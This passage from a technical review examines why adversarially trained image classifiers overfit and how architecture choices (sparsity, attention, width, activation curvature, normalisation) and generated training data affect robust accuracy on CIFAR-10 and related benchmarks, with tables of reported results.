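Sparsity also varies widely for the same architecture. ResNet's was 0.15 in the smaller experiments and 0.92 on ImageNet. This partly supports the sparsity explanation, because the ViT's lead over ResNet in worst-case accuracy was much smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. However, convolutional networks can become very sparse without attention layers, and ResNet's worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was still lower than the ViT's.

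### Three experiments on the architectures

The most direct test is to make a convolutional network sparser. Liu and colleagues did this by adding an l1 penalty to ResNet's training, which improved it by only about 2 points. ResNet's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 19 points below that of PVTv2, the best transformer in the ranking, so sparsity of this kind accounts for little of the difference.

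They also varied the number of attention stages in CoAtNet, whose four main stages can each use convolution or attention.

| Stages, in order | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convolution, convolution, convolution, convolution | 27.64% |
| Convolution, attention, convolution, convolution | 26.69% |
| Convolution, attention, attention, convolution | 29.96% |
| Convolution, attention, attention, attention | 30.30% |

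Accuracy falls by about one point with one attention stage, rises by 3.3 points when a second is added, and barely changes with a third. Using attention in three of the four stages gains 2.7 points in total. The version with no attention is already 13 points ahead of ResNet, so most of CoAtNet's advantage comes from something else in its design or size.

Patch size had a much larger effect. Reducing the width of PVTv2's patches from 4 pixels to 1 lowered its worst-case accuracy from 33.54% to 21.10%, although its accuracy under the training attack rose. The network still used attention, but its results now resembled WideResNet's.

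This result suggests that locality could be the explanation instead. A network that starts from single pixels can use very fine local detail, as convolutional networks do, and that detail may help against l-infinity attacks without helping against l2 or l1 attacks. Sparsity can explain the result only if smaller patches also make the weights much less sparse.

### The bound and the ranking concern different gaps

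The complexity bound limits the robust generalisation gap, but the ranking depends mostly on unseen l2 and l1 attacks. A network could have a small robust generalisation gap and a large gap between seen and unseen attacks, or the reverse.

The theory for other norms makes the mismatch worse. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis of linear classifiers to attacks in any lp norm and shows when the dimension term appears. According to *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024), this analysis supports limiting whichever norm of the weights determines how much margin the attack can remove, which is the l1 norm only for l-infinity attacks.

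Sparse weights can therefore help against one attack and hurt against another. The table compares two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, both with weights that have an l2 norm of 1. One spreads this norm equally over all 3,072 inputs, and the other over only 307 of them. As before, the calculation ignores the limits of the pixel range.

| Non-zero weights | Margin lost, l-infinity 8/255 | Margin lost, l2 128/255 | Margin lost, l1 2000/255 |
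|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 307 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In the linear case, sparsity reduces the damage from the l-infinity attack by two-thirds, makes no difference to the l2 attack and triples the damage from the l1 attack. The networks in the ranking show nearly the opposite pattern, since PVTv2 trails WideResNet under l-infinity attacks but is well ahead under l2 and l1 attacks. Deep networks may behave differently from linear ones, but if so, a bound derived from the linear case is weak support for the sparsity explanation.

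### Removing weights during adversarial training

In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence on the robust generalisation gap. They kept the architecture the same and set most of its weights to exactly zero. Their main experiments trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

One of their methods, Flying Bird, starts with a random sparse network. Every 2,000 updates, it removes some of the smallest weights and restores the same number of missing ones where the loss has the largest gradient. A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts how many weights it keeps. It removes more when the gap between training and validation accuracy is widening, and restores more when the validation loss has stopped changing.

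The table gives robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The training accuracies are the final test accuracy plus the reported gap, which assumes that the gap was measured at the end of training. "Small dense" is an ordinary network with as few weights as the 90% sparse ones.

| Network | Weights removed | Final training accuracy | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
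| Full network | None | 82.43% | 51.10% | 43.61% | 38.82 |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% at the start | 71.40% | 51.70% | 47.51% | 23.89 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% at the start | 64.43% | 50.88% | 49.27% | 15.16 |
| Random pruning | 90% | 60.08% | 47.09% | 44.97% | 15.11 |
| Small dense | None | 59.34% | 46.81% | 45.48% | 13.86 |

At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird+ narrows the gap by 23.7 points. Lower training accuracy accounts for 18.0 points and higher final test accuracy for 5.7. Its best test accuracy is slightly below the full network's, so someone who stops training at the right time gains little robustness from sparsity, although the sparse network needs much less compute to run.

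The small dense network has the narrowest gap, which suggests that having fewer weights is enough to narrow it. However, Flying Bird+ is still 3.8 points more robust on test images at the end of training. The pattern of connections therefore matters for accuracy, as Chen and colleagues argue, but the gap mostly reflects how closely the network can fit its attacked training images. This capacity explanation doesn't need the l1 bound.

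The effect is clearer in a larger network. With a Wide ResNet, Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity narrowed the gap from 52.60 to 46.73 points, entirely because training accuracy fell from 99.4% to 93.6%. Final test accuracy stayed at 46.8%. Robust overfitting became slightly worse, as test accuracy fell by 8.52 points late in training instead of 7.90.

Results for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack are similar. At 80% sparsity, Flying Bird+ reduced the gap from 35.30 to 21.73 points and raised final test accuracy from 41.59% to 44.09%, but its best test accuracy was 47.06%, slightly below the full network's 47.41%.

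Chen and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises large perturbations instead of capping them and so comes closer to testing an unseen attack. At their best checkpoints, the full network had 75.76% accuracy against it and Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity had 76.00%, so sparsity made almost no difference until late in training. Accuracies this high suggest that the attack was weak with their settings.

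Sparse training may help partly because it makes the loss around the trained weights flatter. Chen and colleagues plotted this loss and found it much flatter for the Flying Bird networks than for the full network. Liu and colleagues plotted the loss landscapes of PVTv2 and ResNet, but these architectures also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of flatness.

### Adding attention to state-space models

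If attention layers reduce the robust generalisation gap, adding them to another kind of network should narrow it. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, found the opposite. A state-space model reads its input as a sequence, here one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image at a time, and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. At step k it computes

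$$x_k = \bar{A}\,x_{k-1} + \bar{B}\,u_k, \qquad y_k = \bar{C}\,x_k$$

where u is the input, x the hidden state and y the output. A perturbation of an early pixel stays in the hidden state and affects later outputs. Qi and colleagues prove that if the matrices are the same for every input, the expected output error has a lower bound that grows with the length of the sequence.

The comparison covers five designs, each with four layers and trained for 180 epochs with an l-infinity budget of 0.031. DSS uses fixed matrices, Mamba computes some of its matrices from the input, and Mega combines a state-space layer with attention. The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10 and includes a version of DSS with an added scaling module.

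| Model | Training | Clean, best checkpoint | Best PGD | Final PGD | AutoAttack, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSS | PGD | 64.92% | 37.31% | 37.07% | 31.65% |
| Mamba | PGD | 58.69% | 35.98% | 35.07% | 33.07% |
| Mega | PGD | 72.54% | 40.53% | 30.68% | 25.79% |
| DSS with scaling | PGD | 70.44% | 40.68% | 39.88% | 28.48% |
| DSS | TRADES | 65.08% | 37.44% | 36.99% | 32.55% |
| Mamba | TRADES | 60.93% | 34.84% | 32.75% | 29.87% |
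| Mega | TRADES | 71.01% | 43.65% | 42.63% | 37.50% |
| DSS with scaling | TRADES | 69.39% | 41.24% | 41.04% | 37.56% |

With PGD training, Mega reached its best robust accuracy at epoch 39 and then lost almost ten points. Its robust accuracy on training images ended more than 40 points above its test accuracy. With TRADES, it lost only one point after its peak, but the gap was still more than 20 points.

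Qi and colleagues write that Mega was the most robust design under both PGD and AutoAttack, but their figures support this for TRADES training and not for PGD training. With PGD training, Mega had the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the five designs. This was 14.7 points below its accuracy under PGD attacks, so much of its apparent advantage disappears when the attack is stronger. Whether attention improved robustness therefore depended on the training loss.

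To find the source of the overfitting, Qi and colleagues measured how much the network's internal features differed between clean and attacked versions of the same image, before and after each component. After PGD training, attention reduced this difference by more than 90% on training images but only about 60% on test images. The other components showed no comparable drop. This is fairly direct evidence that the attention layers had fitted the perturbations of the training images.

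The scaling module tests whether a simpler component could give the same benefit. It computes a multiplier and an offset from each output of the state-space layer:

$$y_k \;\rightarrow\; \sigma(L_1 y_k)\odot y_k + \sigma(L_2 y_k)$$

Here L₁ and L₂ are learned linear maps, σ is an activation function (ReLU in the table) and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With TRADES and this module, DSS matched Mega under AutoAttack, and the late decline under PGD was only 0.2 points. Qi and colleagues conclude that attention helps mainly by rescaling features according to the input. Liu and colleagues' simplified block lacks this ability.

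The module was less reliable with PGD training. The ReLU version raised the PGD accuracy of DSS by 3.4 points but lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 3.2 points, while versions with two other activation functions improved both. Mega also differs from DSS in its state-space layer, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of attention. Still, a gap of more than 40 points makes it hard to argue that attention layers improve robust generalisation in general.

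### When a transformer can overfit without harm

Attention may narrow or widen the gap, depending on the data and the perturbation budget. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that a simplified transformer can fit its attacked training examples almost perfectly and still withstand attacks on new ones, a combination called benign overfitting.

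Their artificial examples resemble those of Li and Li. Each example has M patches, one of which contains the signal. Each patch has d numbers, the signal has length ‖μ‖ and the noise has standard deviation σ. The signals for the two classes are at right angles to each other. The attacker can move every patch by up to ε in the l2 norm. Unlike the block in Liu and colleagues' theorem, this transformer computes its attention from the input.

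What happens in training depends on the number of examples N and on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d). In the table, h is the size of the vectors that the attention layer uses to compare patches.

| Budget | What attention does | Condition on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about ‖μ‖/log h | Learns to focus on the signal, much as in ordinary training | N × SNR² above a constant |
| Larger, up to a constant times ‖μ‖ | Stays almost uniform, so the network acts as a linear model | N × SNR² above a constant divided by the target training loss |
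| ‖μ‖ or more | Can't help, because no classifier has a robust error below 25% | None is sufficient |

For the two smaller ranges of budget, the bound on robust test error simplifies to

$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\epsilon)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for some constant C, as if the attack shortened the signal by ε. With 20 training examples and constants of 1, the small-budget condition requires an SNR of at least 0.22. With a moderate budget and a target loss of 0.01, the required SNR is ten times higher, and training takes M times as many steps.

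Attention therefore helps in this model when the attack budget ε is small, because it finds the signal faster and with less data. At moderate budgets it no longer selects patches, and the network has no advantage over a linear model. An attacker can also make the classes indistinguishable well before ε reaches ‖μ‖, because the point halfway between the two signals is only about 0.71‖μ‖ from each.

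In experiments with 2 to 22 artificial training examples, Zhang and colleagues found that the boundary between high and low robust test accuracy followed N × SNR², as the theorem predicts. They report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet, and with a full-size ViT. For these tests they rescaled the images and added random noise to control the SNR. Their basic l2 attack had a budget of only 5% of the signal strength, so it mainly tests the case where attention should work normally according to the theory.

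None of these conditions involves sparse weights, and earlier papers proved that benign overfitting can also occur in adversarially trained linear and two-layer networks. The theory thus explains when a transformer can have a small robust generalisation gap, but not why its gap would be smaller than a convolutional network's. It also doesn't describe standard CIFAR-10 training very well, because overfitting there is far from benign. At the usual l-infinity budget, Wide ResNets that fit almost all their attacked training images still have gaps of about 50 points.

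## How do width, depth, activation functions and normalisation change the gap?

Transformers and convolutional networks differ in many ways, so changing one part of a single design gives a cleaner comparison. However, most studies that do this report only robust accuracy on test images, which can rise while the robust generalisation gap grows.

### Width

Extra width raised both robust test accuracy and the gap in Li and Li's Wide ResNets, partly because larger networks can fit attacked training images that smaller ones can't. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that none of the 60 had learned robustly by its best checkpoint. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2 (a small convolutional network), 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet.

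How much width helps on test images depends on the training loss, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found. (This is not the group that proposed AWP.) They write the loss for each image as

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\max_{x'}\big[L(\theta, x', y) - L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the loss on the clean image, and the bracket is the extra loss an attack can cause. Setting λ to 1 gives plain adversarial training, and replacing the bracket with the Kullback–Leibler penalty gives TRADES. A larger λ puts more weight on robustness here, whereas it puts less in the earlier TRADES formula.

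The table shows results for 34-layer Wide ResNets trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and attacked with 20-step PGD. Stability is the share of test images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not that class is correct.

| Width factor | Clean, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust, λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
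| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

With λ at 6, the value from the original TRADES paper, doubling the width factor from 5 to 10 brings no benefit. With the best λ for each network, doubling the width adds 0.8 points. Researchers had often tuned λ on small networks and reused it on wide ones, which hid some of the benefit of width. Plain adversarial training has the same problem, and its widest network had 50.12% robust accuracy at λ = 1 and 55.78% at λ = 2, the highest λ tried.

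With TRADES at λ = 6, the widest network isn't really easier to attack than the narrowest. The share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy) is 63% for the narrowest network and 64% for the widest. With plain adversarial training at λ = 1, the share falls from 62% to 59%. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are less stable under attack, but their measure of stability also includes images that the network gets wrong both before and after the attack, and narrow networks get more images wrong.

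None of these figures includes robust training accuracy. Wu and colleagues also halved the learning rate every epoch after the 75th to prevent overfitting, so their results can't show whether a larger λ narrows the gap in wide networks.

### Where to put the capacity

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied where in a network to add capacity. A 34-layer Wide ResNet normally has three stages of five blocks each. They trained all 125 versions with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage on CIFAR-10. The standard network ranked 45th in robust test accuracy under PGD. The top five all had one or three blocks in the last stage, and the best (9, 7 and 1 blocks) had about half the parameters of the standard network.

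Narrowing the last stage worked equally well. Cutting its width factor from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy from about 52% to 54.99% and left the network with 17 million parameters. Removing the stage lowered robust accuracy by two points. Doubling all the widths of the improved network, to 20, 20 and 8, quadrupled its size but added only 0.36 points.

These comparisons used plain adversarial training with the same recipe for every network. Since wide networks need a larger λ, the biggest versions may have done badly partly because the recipe didn't suit them. A fairer test compares WRN-34-12, which has a width factor of 12 throughout, with WRN-34-R, which is almost the same size but has factors of 20, 20 and 8.

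| Training | Network | Best PGD | Final PGD | Best AutoAttack | Final AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | WRN-34-12 | 53.09% | 49.92% | 49.18% | 46.06% |
| Plain PGD | WRN-34-R | 55.35% | 51.08% | 50.03% | 46.75% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-12 | 56.01% | 53.02% | 51.83% | 48.48% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-R | 57.66% | 55.15% | 53.46% | 50.90% |

The redesign helps in every column, but with plain PGD training the gain at the best checkpoint is 2.3 points under PGD and only 0.9 under AutoAttack. The redesign has no consistent effect on robust overfitting: the late decline under AutoAttack grew slightly with plain training, from 3.1 to 3.3 points, and shrank with TRADES, from 3.4 to 2.6. Huang and colleagues don't report robust training accuracy either, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

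Their explanation uses the Lipschitz constant, as the law of robustness does. For a fully connected network with random weights, they prove that the constant's expected value is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ the standard deviation of its weights. The bound grows with width if σⱼ stays the same. But a common way of choosing the starting weights, He initialisation, sets σ to √(2/h). For layers of equal width, each factor is then 2√h × √(2/h), or about 2.83, whatever the width. The theorem therefore gives a clear reason to worry about depth, since the factors multiply, but a much weaker one to worry about width.

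Measurements on trained networks support the explanation better. Narrowing the last stage made both that stage and the whole network less sensitive to attacks, while narrowing the first stage reduced only that stage's sensitivity. Huang and colleagues suggest that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

### Depth and initialisation

The starting weights are central to Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*. They study how much a network's output changes, on average, under a small random perturbation. With He initialisation, the change per unit of perturbation is at most a constant times

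$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

for a network with L layers of width m, d inputs and o outputs. As the width grows, the left-hand term rises until m = L³/2, which is 500 for ten layers, and then fades away. Extra width therefore makes the bound worse at first and better later, and eventually makes no difference. Extra depth makes it worse.

LeCun initialisation, which halves the variance of the weights, multiplies the bound by (1/√2)^(L−2). This factor is 1/16 for ten layers, so depth now appears to help. But the halved variance makes the signal fade from layer to layer, which also makes deep networks hard to train. The measure is based on absolute changes in the output, so shrinking every output score would improve it without changing any classification.

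Zhu and colleagues confirmed these trends on MNIST with networks of 2 to 10 layers. Their theory covers networks trained on clean examples and exposed to random perturbations, which do far less harm than attacks. It may help explain why earlier theories about width conflicted, but it doesn't predict the robust generalisation gap.

Theories that do address the gap also disagree about network size. Xiao and colleagues' bound grows with both width and depth. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, argues that the difference between complexity with and without an attack needn't depend on either, and reports experiments in which it didn't increase sharply as networks grew. In exchange, Chu's bound gives up the usual 1/√n improvement with more training examples. It also limits only the complexity the attack adds, so a wider network could still have a larger gap.

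### Activation functions

The usual activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in the input can alter the gradient abruptly. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that this harms training by making both the search for adversarial perturbations and the weight updates less accurate. Replacing ReLU with smooth functions in a ResNet-50 raised robustness substantially and barely changed clean accuracy. The switch to GELU that let a ResNet-50 catch up with a transformer on ImageNet is consistent with this explanation.

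*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla et al., 2021) points to a different property, the activation function's curvature, defined as its highest second derivative. The paper measures robust accuracy on both training and test images. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs, ordered from highest curvature to lowest. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so it is included as a baseline.

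| Activation | Robust training accuracy | Final robust test accuracy | Early-stopped robust test accuracy | Final gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% | 45.06 |
| ReLU (baseline) | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% | 33.21 |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% | 16.14 |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% | 7.82 |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% | 7.24 |

(The test attack had 20 steps and five restarts, while training used ten steps and one. If the training accuracies come from the weaker attack, all the gaps are slightly too large.)

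Switching from ReLU to SiLU narrows the gap by 26 points, but only because robust training accuracy falls by the same amount. Robust test accuracy also falls, slightly at the end of training and by 1.7 points with early stopping. The benefit is clearer on CIFAR-100, where ReLU overfits more. SiLU cuts the gap from 61.1 to 13.5 points and raises final robust test accuracy from 18.81% to 24.29%, although early stopping gives about 26% with either function.

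A second experiment varied the curvature by changing β in the activation function x · sigmoid(βx), which has a maximum curvature of β/2. This function is SiLU when β is 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 widened the gap from 1.8 to 38.6 points. But final robust test accuracy also rose, from 45.24% to 50.63%, and was highest in the network with the widest gap.

Smoothness can't explain these results. LiSHT is smooth but has a larger gap than ReLU. Leaky ReLU, which has a corner like ReLU but a slope of k instead of zero for negative inputs, narrowed the gap to 4.0 points when k was 0.5. The two papers may describe different situations. Better gradients should help most when a network fits its attacked training images poorly, which is more likely on ImageNet. Low curvature should help most when the network fits them too closely.

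Singla and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the effect of curvature. In a two-layer network, the second derivative of the output with respect to the image is proportional to the second derivative of the activation function. If the output curves less, an attacker may need a larger perturbation to reach the decision boundary. For example, if the output score is 0.1 from the boundary and its slope is 1, the attacker has to move the image by 0.1 when there is no curvature, but only by 0.073 when there is a curvature of 10 in the same direction.

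This argument applies to training and test images alike, so it doesn't explain a difference between them. A simpler explanation is that the network loses capacity. As β approaches 0 or k approaches 1, the activation function becomes a straight line, and a network without a non-linear step is a linear classifier. Nearly straight functions should make the attacked training images harder to fit, as the training accuracies show.

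Extra width can compensate for using ReLU instead of SiLU. A Wide ResNet with SiLU and a width factor of 4 finished training about as robust as one with ReLU and a factor of 15. At large widths, SiLU no longer had a clear advantage.

### Normalisation

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which subtracts each feature's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. At test time, the network uses averages stored during training instead. Attacks shift a feature's average, which causes a problem when a batch mixes clean and attacked images. If a batch contains both in equal numbers, and a feature averages 1 on the clean images and 2 on the attacked ones, the layer subtracts 1.5 and centres neither group.

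Keeping separate averages for the two groups solves this during training, but at test time we don't know whether an image has been attacked, so we don't know which averages to use. Removing the normalisation layer avoids that choice but makes training harder. Neither argument implies that the gap would grow or shrink. Huang et al. and Singla et al. did not vary normalisation, so their experiments provide no evidence about its effect. A useful test would change only the normalisation and report robust accuracy on both training and test images.

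### Design rules and architecture search

Other researchers have combined many small choices into design rules. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) drew up 18 guidelines after comparing components under fixed parameter budgets, which prevented a component from scoring better merely by making the network larger. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) proposes a new residual block and a rule for scaling depth and width, and describes both as based on experiments rather than theory.

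Such rules add little to an already strong recipe. *Robust Principles*, a later paper by Peng and colleagues, modified the Wide ResNet in a leading recipe and raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.69% to 71.07%, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The gain amounts to 38 of the 10,000 test images. A single accuracy of this size has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

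Architecture search lets an algorithm choose a network's connections. Huang and colleagues report that earlier searches favoured densely connected designs, and that combining search with adversarial training is extremely slow. They also trained, with plain PGD, a network found by DARTS, a standard search method. It had 6.58 million parameters and reached 49.98% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint. This was no better than a hand-designed DenseNet-121 of about the same size, which reached 50.34%. WRN-34-12, which is ten times larger, reached 49.18%.

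Shrinking the last part of the DARTS network to 2.53 million parameters in total raised its best PGD accuracy from 54.23% to 55.01% and reduced the late decline from 4.8 to 2.7 points. (Its AutoAttack figures are identical to those of the modified DenseNet, which looks like a copying error.)

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) learns its activation functions instead of using fixed ones. Each connection applies its own flexible curve to its input, and each unit adds up the results. In *KAN-Robust-Bench*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) adversarially trained three KAN image classifiers with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with SVHN for comparison.

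| Network | Epochs | Clean | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 50 steps, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-Mixers | 50 | 74.42% | 54.85% | 41.38% | 68.90% |
| KANICE | 200 | 84.55% | 63.28% | 37.99% | 51.00% |
| PoolKANNeXt | 30 | 85.27% | 64.04% | 54.61% | 63.03% |

PoolKANNeXt does as well under PGD as many Wide ResNets, but this isn't evidence that learned activations help, because the benchmark includes no conventional network and PoolKANNeXt also borrows heavily from ConvNeXt. The three networks trained for different numbers of epochs at different learning rates, and their ranking changes on SVHN. KANICE contains batch normalisation and trained on mixed batches of clean and attacked images, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

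Meymani and Razavi-Far's PGD results are upper bounds on robustness, although they describe them as lower bounds because more steps hardly changed them. The benchmark doesn't include AutoAttack, and its Carlini–Wagner attack left undefended networks with 25% to 28% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With no cap on the perturbation, the attack should have reduced that accuracy to nearly zero. It probably missed many adversarial examples, so the results can't give a reliable unseen-attack gap.

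Earlier comparisons of KANs with conventional networks gave conflicting results. In the studies that Meymani and Razavi-Far review, a KAN lost more accuracy under attack than a conventional network on MNIST, but convolutional KANs were generally more robust than convolutional networks of similar size. The benchmark doesn't report robust training accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether flexible activation functions widen the gap, as the curvature results would suggest.

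### How large the effects are

The table shows how each change affects robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, at the best or early-stopped checkpoint. Within each row, the training method is the same before and after the change, except for λ where stated.

| Change | Test accuracy, PGD | Test accuracy, AutoAttack | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width factor 1 to 10, TRADES, best λ for each | +8.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
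| λ from 6 to 18, width factor 10, TRADES | +2.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Narrower last stage, same total size, plain PGD training | +2.3 | +0.9 | Not reported |
| Narrower last stage, same total size, TRADES | +1.7 | +1.6 | Not reported |
| ReLU to SiLU, ResNet-18, plain PGD training | −1.7 | Not reported | −26.0 |
| *Robust Principles* design, leading recipe | Not reported | +0.4 | Not reported |

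The training recipes differ between rows, so differences of about one point mean little. Only a large increase in width clearly has more effect than the choice of when to stop training, which changed WRN-34-12's accuracy under PGD by 3.2 points. The activation function had by far the largest measured effect on the gap, but it didn't make the early-stopped network more robust.

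## How far does more training data close the gap?

Adding a million generated images to CIFAR-10 raises a Wide ResNet's best robust test accuracy by about nine percentage points and removes its decline late in training. Few changes to a network's design help as much. Extra data also narrows the robust generalisation gap, but the most robust networks still misclassify about a quarter of attacked test images.

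### Extra images without labels

Robustness needs more examples than accuracy does, but the extra examples may not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved this for the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). A classifier trained on a few labelled examples is fairly accurate on clean data, so it can label new ones. Even if only 58% of these "pseudo-labels" are right, averaging the examples preserves about a sixth of the signal, while the noise shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

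Their practical method, robust self-training, is the kind of semi-supervised training that Rice and colleagues later tested. An ordinary classifier labels the extra images, and a new network trains on the original and extra images together, here with TRADES. For CIFAR-10, they took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and excluded any close to a test image. Robust test accuracy under their strongest PGD attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 0%, so the extra images help only with adversarial training.

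Carmon and colleagues tested whether labels matter by removing them from SVHN's 531,000 extra images. With a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels. On CIFAR-10, training on 8,000 labelled images plus the 500,000 unlabelled ones beat training on all 50,000 labelled images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently used unlabelled images from the same collection.

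More data also reduces the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, and the clean test error of adversarial training came closer to that of ordinary training as the subsets grew. They explain this with an example of points on a line. A robust function has to be flat around every point, which turns a simple slope into a staircase that takes more examples to learn. By contrast, Chen, Min and colleagues proved that the gap widens with more data for some simple models.

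### Images from a generator

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced it with artificial images, in three steps:

1. Train an image generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Generate a million new images and label them with the classifier.
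3. Adversarially train a new network on batches that mix original and generated images.

They compared several generators. DDPM is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are older designs that produce an image in one pass. The crudest generator fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and produced only coloured blurs.

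Gowal and colleagues found each generated image's nearest neighbour, using another network's features, to see what each generator added. Ideally, a third of the neighbours would be training images, a third test images and a third other generated images. The table also gives a Wide ResNet's robust test accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, under a set of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

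| Images added | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour also generated | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 54.44% |
| Gaussian blurs | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 60.73% |

Even the blurry images helped slightly. For 90% of the images blended by mixup, the nearest neighbour was a training image, so mixup adds little that is new. The choice of generator also affects robust overfitting. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested three generators, and only DDPM's images prevented the decline in robust accuracy late in training.

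### Why a generator that saw only the original images can help

Gowal and colleagues prove that, for a network of unlimited capacity, images from a generator trained on 50,000 images are as good as real ones under three conditions. The classifier that labels the images must label every realistic image correctly, the generator must not produce images that fool that classifier, and every kind of realistic image must have some chance of appearing. With limited capacity, the generated images must also follow the true distribution, which would explain why better generators give better results. In practice, the classifier doesn't have to be perfect. One with only 74.47% accuracy still led to 58.15% robust accuracy, less than three points below the result with a 95.68% accurate one.

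These results also limit how much of the gap a shortage of data can explain. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator first. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 images were too few to allow more robustness, training on images generated from them couldn't help. Plain adversarial training must therefore leave some of the information in those images unused. A plausible reason is that a network can memorise a small region around each of 50,000 images, but not around each of several million.

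Extra real images still help, even when they are used only to train an image generator. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested generated data on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Accuracy reached 31.30% with a generator trained on all of ImageNet, although the two runs also mixed original and generated images in different proportions.

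### What happens to training accuracy and the late decline

Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model, EDM, which generates images of a requested class, so the images need no separate labelling step. They varied the number of generated images but kept the number of training updates the same. The table shows robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a Wide ResNet trained for 400 epochs with TRADES.

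| Generated images | Best, 40-step PGD | Final, 40-step PGD | Final, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.66% | 46.47% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 59.85% | 54.95% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 61.69% | 60.32% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 63.85% | 63.69% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 64.67% | 64.50% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 65.35% | 65.23% | 64.51% |

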